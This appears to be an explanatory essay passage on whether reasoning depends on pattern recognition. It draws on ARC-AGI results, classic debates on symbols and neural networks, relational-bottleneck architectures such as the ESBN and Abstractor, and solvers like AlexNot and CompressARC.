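Some evidence suggests that stronger models make more humanlike mistakes. LeGris and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish human errors from machine errors, using the programs that reproduced each error. The classifiers could identify errors from model configurations that were less accurate than people, but did little better than chance on the two configurations that were more accurate. People and models still tended to fail on different puzzles, however.

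The high scores of late 2026 also put a rough limit on how often models could have used unintended rules. When o3 used such a rule, it produced the right grid only about 55% of the time. If the same were true on ARC-AGI-2, a model that scored 95% with one guess per puzzle could have used unintended rules on at most about 11% of the puzzles. The official test allows two guesses, which loosens the limit, and a better model may find unintended rules that succeed more often. A model could also produce the correct grids with a reliable rule about cells and coordinates that doesn't use the idea of an object.

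## Whether reasoning needs pattern recognition

A solver that gets the mirror puzzle right with a rule about cells and coordinates may never have noticed a shape or a symmetry. Did it need pattern recognition at all? People who say that reasoning depends on pattern recognition can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others:

- **Dependence:** reasoning can't work without some pattern recognition. A solver that finds and applies rules without recognising anything would refute this claim.
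- **Identity:** reasoning is nothing more than pattern recognition on a large enough scale. A system that recognises everything relevant in a problem, and still fails until it gets something else, would count against it.
- **Separation:** reasoning needs a recognition module distinct from the language system. A single network that does both jobs, with no such division inside it, would refute it.

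If even one system solves a set of puzzles without a particular component, that component isn't necessary for those puzzles. Failures can't prove that a component is necessary, however many systems fail without it, because they may be failing for other reasons.

### Similarity and shared structure

Chollet divides abstraction into two kinds. Value-centric abstraction groups things by how similar they are, as when a person recognises a chair of an unfamiliar design. Program-centric abstraction groups things by exact structure. Words and grids are very different, but the Python expression `[::-1]` can reverse both the letters of a word and a row of a grid. A solver that only compared their appearance would miss what the two operations share.

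Neural networks are good at judging similarity, and program search is good at finding shared structure. Chollet thinks that people constantly combine these two abilities and that AI must too, for example by using a neural network to predict which programs are promising and guide the search toward them. He therefore thinks that reasoning needs pattern recognition in practice, but he does not consider them the same thing.

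His textbook, Deep Learning with Python, attributes the failures of language models to overreliance on similarity. It argues that a model's success at a problem depends entirely on how familiar the problem is, not on how complex it is. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered incorrectly when asked whether ten kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers is heavier, a small variation on a well-known riddle in which the weights are equal. The general claim looks too strong now that models score above 90% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, unless those tasks count as familiar too.

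Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell give recognition a much larger role in reasoning. They treat making an analogy as high-level perception, or seeing what kind of situation one is in. Their program Copycat, from the 1980s and early 1990s, worked on letter puzzles such as: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *xyz* change to? The obvious rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but nothing follows *z*. One solution is to see *xyz* as running backwards from *z*, just as *abc* runs forwards from *a*. The *x* then changes to the letter before it, giving *wyz*.

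The solver can't fully interpret *xyz* before looking for the rule, because the right interpretation depends on which rule works. Hofstadter therefore objected to analogy programs that start from a description written by the programmer, since choosing the description is a large part of solving the problem. GPT-4's improvement when given ready-made lists of objects fits this objection. So does Land's experience that a fixed pipeline that began with object-finding made results worse. If Hofstadter and Mitchell are right, reasoning depends on recognition, but it is a mistake to build recognition as a separate first stage.

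### Structured symbols and the reply from neural networks

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known argument that thought needs more than a network of associations. As Griffiths and colleagues summarise it, anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system that can represent one sentence can also represent the other, because both use the same parts and the same rules for combining them. A traditional neural network might learn one without the other, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks are not viable models of the mind.

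Paul Smolensky replied that a network's activity can have structure too. Suppose that lists of numbers (vectors) stand for *dogs* and *cats*. Simply adding them loses the information about who chases whom, because dogs + cats equals cats + dogs. Smolensky's solution gives each role its own vector and multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, an operation written ⊗:

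sentence = dogs ⊗ chaser + cats ⊗ chased

If the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying the sentence by the *chaser* vector gives back exactly *dogs*:

sentence · chaser = dogs × (chaser · chaser) + cats × (chased · chaser) = dogs × 1 + cats × 0

Swapping the animals gives a different sentence made from the same four vectors. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that a network could use such vectors but nothing forces it to, whereas a symbolic system must treat the two sentences alike. This is a reasonable point about explaining human minds, but it matters less for building machines, where a working design only needs to be possible and trainable.

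Making these systems trainable turned out to be the harder part. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, point out that early versions relied on symbols their designers specified in advance. A recent descendant, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, uses structured vectors to represent both a network's guesses and the programs it searches through. It reports outperforming brute force by a factor of 235, but it solved only 3.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, which suggests that being able to represent a rule's structure is far from enough to find the rule.

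Griffiths and colleagues argue that one large network could learn both recognition and rule-like behaviour. They concede that a new architecture alone doesn't achieve this, since networks can fail to generalise systematically even after training on perfectly systematic data. Large language models do better. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that didn't appear in its training data, and newer models can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes.

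They attribute much of this to meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning problems instead of one big one. Each problem provides a few examples and tests the network on new cases, so the network learns how to generalise from limited data. Pretraining on varied text may have a similar effect. Griffiths and colleagues also observe that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument suggests. In both people and language models, knowledge about the world interferes with judging whether an argument is logically valid.

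This supports the view that a network can acquire rule-like reasoning without built-in symbols. It supports identity less strongly, because these networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which Griffiths and colleagues regard as products of symbolic systems. Much of the training text records reasoning that people had already done. Language models also train on trillions of words or word pieces, while a person learns language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words.

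### Networks that see only relations

Webb and colleagues propose the relational bottleneck, a way for a network to learn relations from far less data. The part of the network that recognises objects passes only comparisons between them to the part that reasons, so the reasoning part gets no information about what the objects are.

Take the sequences dog, cat, dog and plane, car, plane. A simple version of the bottleneck compares every item with every other, writing 1 for the same and 0 for different:

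```
        dog  cat  dog              plane  car  plane
dog      1    0    1       plane     1     0     1
cat      0    1    0       car       0     1     0
dog      1    0    1       plane     1     0     1
```

The two tables are identical, so whatever the reasoning part learns about one sequence applies to the other. It also applies to objects the network has never seen, as long as the recognising part can tell them apart. A network called CoRelNet works this way, but it uses inner products instead of exact ones and zeros. To compute an inner product, it multiplies two objects' vectors number by number and adds up the results. The more alike two vectors of the same length are, the larger their inner product.

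Webb and colleagues define exactly which tasks suit this design. For objects *x*₁ … *x*_N, the relations are

R = { *r*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) for every pair with *i* ≠ *j* }

A task is relational if some such *R* contains all the information the objects carry about the answer. Discarding the objects then loses no useful information and removes many misleading shortcuts that the network might otherwise learn.

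An earlier design, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), has a memory with two columns. When shown a dog, it stores the dog's vector in one column and a learned marker for the dog's role in the other. When a dog appears again, the network matches its vector to the stored one and retrieves the marker. Only the marker goes to the controller, which does the reasoning, so the controller receives the same information whether the repeated object is a dog or a plane.

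One experiment used 100 possible objects. When all of them appeared in training, most of the networks tested learned patterns such as ABA well. When training left out 95 of the objects and the test used only those 95, only the ESBN still did well. Webb and colleagues report that it can learn such patterns from as few as four examples, while young children need fewer than about 20 and standard networks need thousands. Children bring years of experience to the task, so they can be compared only loosely with the ESBN. Other networks can be compared with it directly, and those with a similar memory but no bottleneck needed about ten times as much training data, so having a memory doesn't explain the ESBN's advantage.

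The ESBN also learned to count somewhat as children do. It learned each number up to about five slowly and then picked up the larger ones quickly, whereas a transformer took roughly the same time to learn every number. The ESBN had learned to stop counting when it reached the requested number, and this procedure was the same whatever the number was.

### The Abstractor

Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, brought the idea to transformers by changing one term in the attention formula. In ordinary self-attention, position *i* in a sequence gathers information from every position *j*:

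self-attention: new *xᵢ* = sum over *j* of softmax(*q*(*xᵢ*) · *k*(*xⱼ*)) × *v*(*xⱼ*)

relational cross-attention: new *xᵢ* = sum over *j* of σ(*q*(*xᵢ*) · *k*(*xⱼ*)) × *sⱼ*

The functions *q*, *k* and *v* are learned. The product of *q* and *k* measures how the two objects are related, and softmax turns these measurements into weights that add up to 1. Self-attention multiplies these weights by *v*(*xⱼ*), which describes the other object, so the result mixes the relation with that object's features. Relational cross-attention replaces *v*(*xⱼ*) with *sⱼ*, a symbol that only identifies the object. In the simplest version, it identifies the object by its place in the sequence. The *x* in *y* = *x*² is a symbol in the same sense. The function σ can be softmax or something simpler.

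Using separate functions *q* and *k* lets the Abstractor represent directional relations. The ordinary inner product of two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't distinguish "A is greater than B" from "B is greater than A". Altabaa and colleagues tested this with 64 random objects in a hidden order. The networks trained on half of all pairs and then had to order pairs they had never seen. The standard CoRelNet and a plain network with no relational design failed completely. The Abstractor and a version of CoRelNet with separate functions learned the order.

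The Abstractor's advantage was largest on tasks that depend on nothing but relations:

- **Sorting.** The networks had to put ten random objects in order. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a standard transformer of similar size, and far fewer than a copy of itself with ordinary attention in place of the relational kind. Training first on a similar ordering helped the Abstractor but not the transformer.
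- **SET.** In this card game, three cards form a set if each of four features, such as colour and number, is either the same on all three or different on all three. The Abstractor clearly beat CoRelNet. After it had learned each feature's same-or-different relation separately, it needed not many more examples than a network that received the correct relations as input.
- **Mathematics.** On five kinds of problem, including differentiation and linear equations, the Abstractor learned faster than a standard transformer and a larger one with about as many parameters as itself. The gains were consistent but smaller than in sorting, since the numbers themselves matter here as well as the relations.

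None of these tasks is a grid puzzle, and grid puzzles are only partly relational. In the mirror puzzle, changing red to green doesn't change which input and output cells match in colour, so a bottleneck would make it easy to apply the rule to new colours. But the solver still has to write down the actual colours, and it can't follow a rule like "make the odd shape red" without knowing which colour is red. For such tasks, Altabaa and colleagues run an ordinary encoder beside the Abstractor and let the network use both.

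*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that takes the bottleneck further. The system compares two objects feature by feature through a shared table, so an unfamiliar object still produces a familiar pattern of agreements and disagreements. It performed well even when very few objects appeared in training. On one type of problem, though, it was less accurate than transformers, and the gap widened as the number of relations grew, possibly because it can compare objects only in pairs.

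Language is also only partly relational. *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (2024) therefore uses both ordinary and relational attention heads in every layer. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, trained such networks on only 10 million words. On a test of telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, their best relational model scored 70.66% and their best standard transformer 68.16%. The largest gains were in areas that depend on sentence structure, such as subject-verb agreement. Accuracy was highest when half the heads were relational, and a larger share didn't help.

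The improvement is real but small, and the two kinds of model differed in a few other design choices. Brasoveanu and colleagues note that in earlier work on web text, the benefit of relational attention shrank as the models grew. This suggests that a bottleneck mostly reduces the amount of data a model needs. The variables inside Llama show that ordinary transformers can also learn relations with enough examples, so the bottleneck isn't necessary for abstract rules.

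The bottleneck also blurs Chollet's division between similarity and structure. Each entry in the table of relations measures how similar two items are, and the rule is a pattern in those entries. A network can therefore build a small piece of program-like structure from similarity comparisons, which neural networks are good at.

### AlexNot, a solver without a neural network

All the networks above learn to recognise objects before they compare them. AlexNot, by Case and Danger, has no neural network and does not adjust weights to learn from other puzzles. It uses an evolutionary search to look for a program that gives the shortest description of a puzzle's demonstrations. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search. In the mirror puzzle, for example, such a matcher could check whether each output is its input reversed and, if so, propose a flip.

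AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, equivalent to 16 of the 120 tasks. Case and Danger estimate that it cost $0.000035 per task, over 5,000 times less than 2025 contest entries with similar scores. The contest tested those entries on private tasks that nobody could see while designing a system, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The method also works outside grids, since a second version rediscovered differential equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business. However, AlexNot's score on the grids is far below the winning score in the 2026 contest.

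AlexNot is good evidence that recognition doesn't have to be neural. Its ordinary code can detect useful structure and solve some puzzles that defeated the best language models when ARC-AGI-2 was new. But it doesn't show that a solver can do without recognition, because its pattern-matchers perform that role. The finished solver contains no neural network, but people wrote the pattern-matchers based on what they notice in grids, and Anthropic's Claude models helped with the code.

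Case and Danger also tested variants of AlexNot to check their three guiding principles, one of which is that intuition is pattern-matching. Such tests can measure how much AlexNot relies on its matchers in the short time it spends on each puzzle, but they can't establish that reasoning in general needs them. A search that fails without its matchers might succeed if it had a thousand times as long to run. Even if a search succeeds without them, its choice of basic operations might be providing the same guidance.

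Case and Danger cite the combined score of 31.53% for AlexNot and NVARC as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. This evidence is thin, because the gain over NVARC's base model alone was only two or three points, not much more than the usual difference between runs. Li and colleagues' experiments with induction and transduction support the claim better, because each method solved dozens of puzzles that the other missed.

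### Reasoning without recognising anything

Taken literally, the claim that reasoning needs pattern recognition is false. A short program could solve the mirror puzzle by trying all eight ways of rotating or reflecting a square grid and comparing each result with the two demonstrations, cell by cell. Only the left-to-right flip fits both. The program finds this rule and applies it to new colours without detecting objects or symmetries, or ranking the options by how promising they look.

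Someone might object that checking whether two cells match is already pattern recognition. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise offers a deeper version of the objection. The tortoise accepts an argument's premises but asks for a further premise stating that the conclusion follows from them, then another stating that it follows from all of those, and so on without end. A reasoner can stop this only by taking some step without first proving that the step is allowed. If taking such a step counts as recognition, then all reasoning depends on recognition, but so does a pocket calculator's arithmetic. The claim that reasoning needs recognition would then be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about how to build a solver.

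The practical version, that reasoning about anything complicated in a realistic amount of time needs some way to narrow the options, is much more plausible. A program can try every candidate when there are only eight, but a rule with several steps soon has far too many. DreamCoder's learned recogniser, AlexNot's pattern-matchers and a language model's predictions about which program to write all narrow the options. Even for the eight-candidate program, the designer had narrowed them in advance, knowing that rotations and reflections were worth trying.

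CompressARC is harder to classify. It trains a new network on each puzzle alone, so it can't be recognising anything from earlier puzzles. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* describes it as doing no search either, in most senses of the word. But its design includes some knowledge of geometry. CompressARC therefore shows that a solver can solve a fair number of puzzles without learned familiarity, but not that it could do so without built-in knowledge of what to look for.

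### Whether recognition is enough

Identity also has a version that is true by definition. If everything a neural network does is pattern recognition, then so is any reasoning it does, and the same would go for a brain. Evidence could test the claim only if "pattern recognition" meant something narrower, such as detecting structure in one pass without intermediate steps.

An example from Arkoudas and Batzoglou shows how much recognition in this sense can do. The problem is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no two connected points match. A solver who spots a loop with an odd number of points, and knows the relevant theorem, can say no immediately. Without the theorem, a solver can take a loop of three points, colour one red and the next blue, and find that the third is connected to both, so neither colour works. Recognition is a powerful shortcut,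 and it may account for a lot of what looks like reasoning in models trained on human writing, but it could replace the derivation here only because someone had already worked out the theorem.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write a proof with a faulty step and then reject the same step when they see it by itself. Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar problem in the paint game, where it noticed what both keys did but never combined them. In these cases, the models seem to have the recognition they need but fail to use it at the right moment. A defender of identity could reply that an error is harder to recognise in the middle of a long proof. That is possible, but the defender would then have to explain why writing out more steps helps.

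Writing more steps before answering does help. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 15 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 at max reasoning effort than at low. Both runs used the same weights, so the network's learned patterns were the same and only the amount it could write before answering changed. The theorems about fixed-depth transformers also suggest that more steps help, although they apply to inputs of unlimited length.

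Each of those extra steps is one pass through the network, so reasoning in a language model may well be made of acts of recognition. But it is more than recognition alone, because in a chain of thought the model also stores intermediate results, compares a rule with the evidence and goes back when the rule fails. A single act of recognition does none of this. In the experiments on Llama, however, researchers found something like variables at work within a single pass. A one-pass answer can therefore involve simple rules, and recognition and reasoning differ by degrees inside a network. This gives some support to the view that the two are the same, but the experiments used a two-pattern task, which is much simpler than a puzzle that requires trying a rule and giving it up.

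### Whether recognition needs its own module

*A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) makes a strong case that progress on ARC will require hybrid systems, with graph networks to work out what connects to what, recurrent parts for repetition and discrete search for combinations, and that larger transformers are the wrong direction. A year later, Frieder scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 with a single language model of 176 billion parameters and software for running programs. The system has no graph network or special recogniser, and the same language model interprets the grid, suggests the rule and writes the code. The argument for hybrids was still partly right, because writing and testing programs is a kind of discrete search.

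Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, splits each ARC-AGI-3 game into two problems. The first, state grounding, is deciding which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. The second, mechanism discovery, is working out how an action changes those objects and writing the rule as a program. On the public games, Schema scored 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, up from 13.33% in the official harness. Other parts of the harness also contributed to that gain, and Schema reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. The split seems useful, but the same unmodified model handles both problems, so Schema isn't evidence that a separate recognition module is needed.

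GPT-6 Astra's compact notes on the games revived the older dispute about symbols. Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, calls them "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works. The notes support Fodor and Pylyshyn's belief in the value of structured symbols. But a neural network writes and reads the notes, so they are equally good evidence that a network can learn to use symbols without a symbolic engine inside it.

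Systems that lack some component offer the most direct tests:

| System | What it works without | What its success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | neural networks and language | whether code could recognise enough for harder puzzles |
| CompressARC | earlier puzzles and language | whether a solver needs built-in knowledge of symmetry |
| Vakde's transformer, TRM and VARC | language | whether a system that *has* language needs a second module |
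| DeepSeek V4 Flash | an outside program that tests its rules | whether separate mechanisms formed inside it during training |

Networks trained only on grids show that a puzzle solver doesn't need language. They recognise patterns but have no language system, so they can't show whether pattern recognition needs to be separate from language in a model that has both. Evidence from people with aphasia shows that the human brain can infer rules after losing most of its language, but a machine might still use the same weights for language and rule inference.

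Extra visual input helped several older models, and a second view of a puzzle may still help weaker ones, so a separate recogniser is useful in some systems. However, it does not seem to be an engineering requirement, because a general language model can now solve most of these puzzles without one.

Language and reasoning could still use separate mechanisms inside a single network. Mahowald and colleagues thought that training might produce this separation, and the attention heads in Llama do divide a simple task into stages. Nobody has shown whether a model that solves ARC-AGI-2 uses one set of mechanisms to find objects in a grid and another to handle English. The base model in Frieder's system is open, so researchers could test for this by switching off the parts most active on grids and checking whether the model still writes normally.
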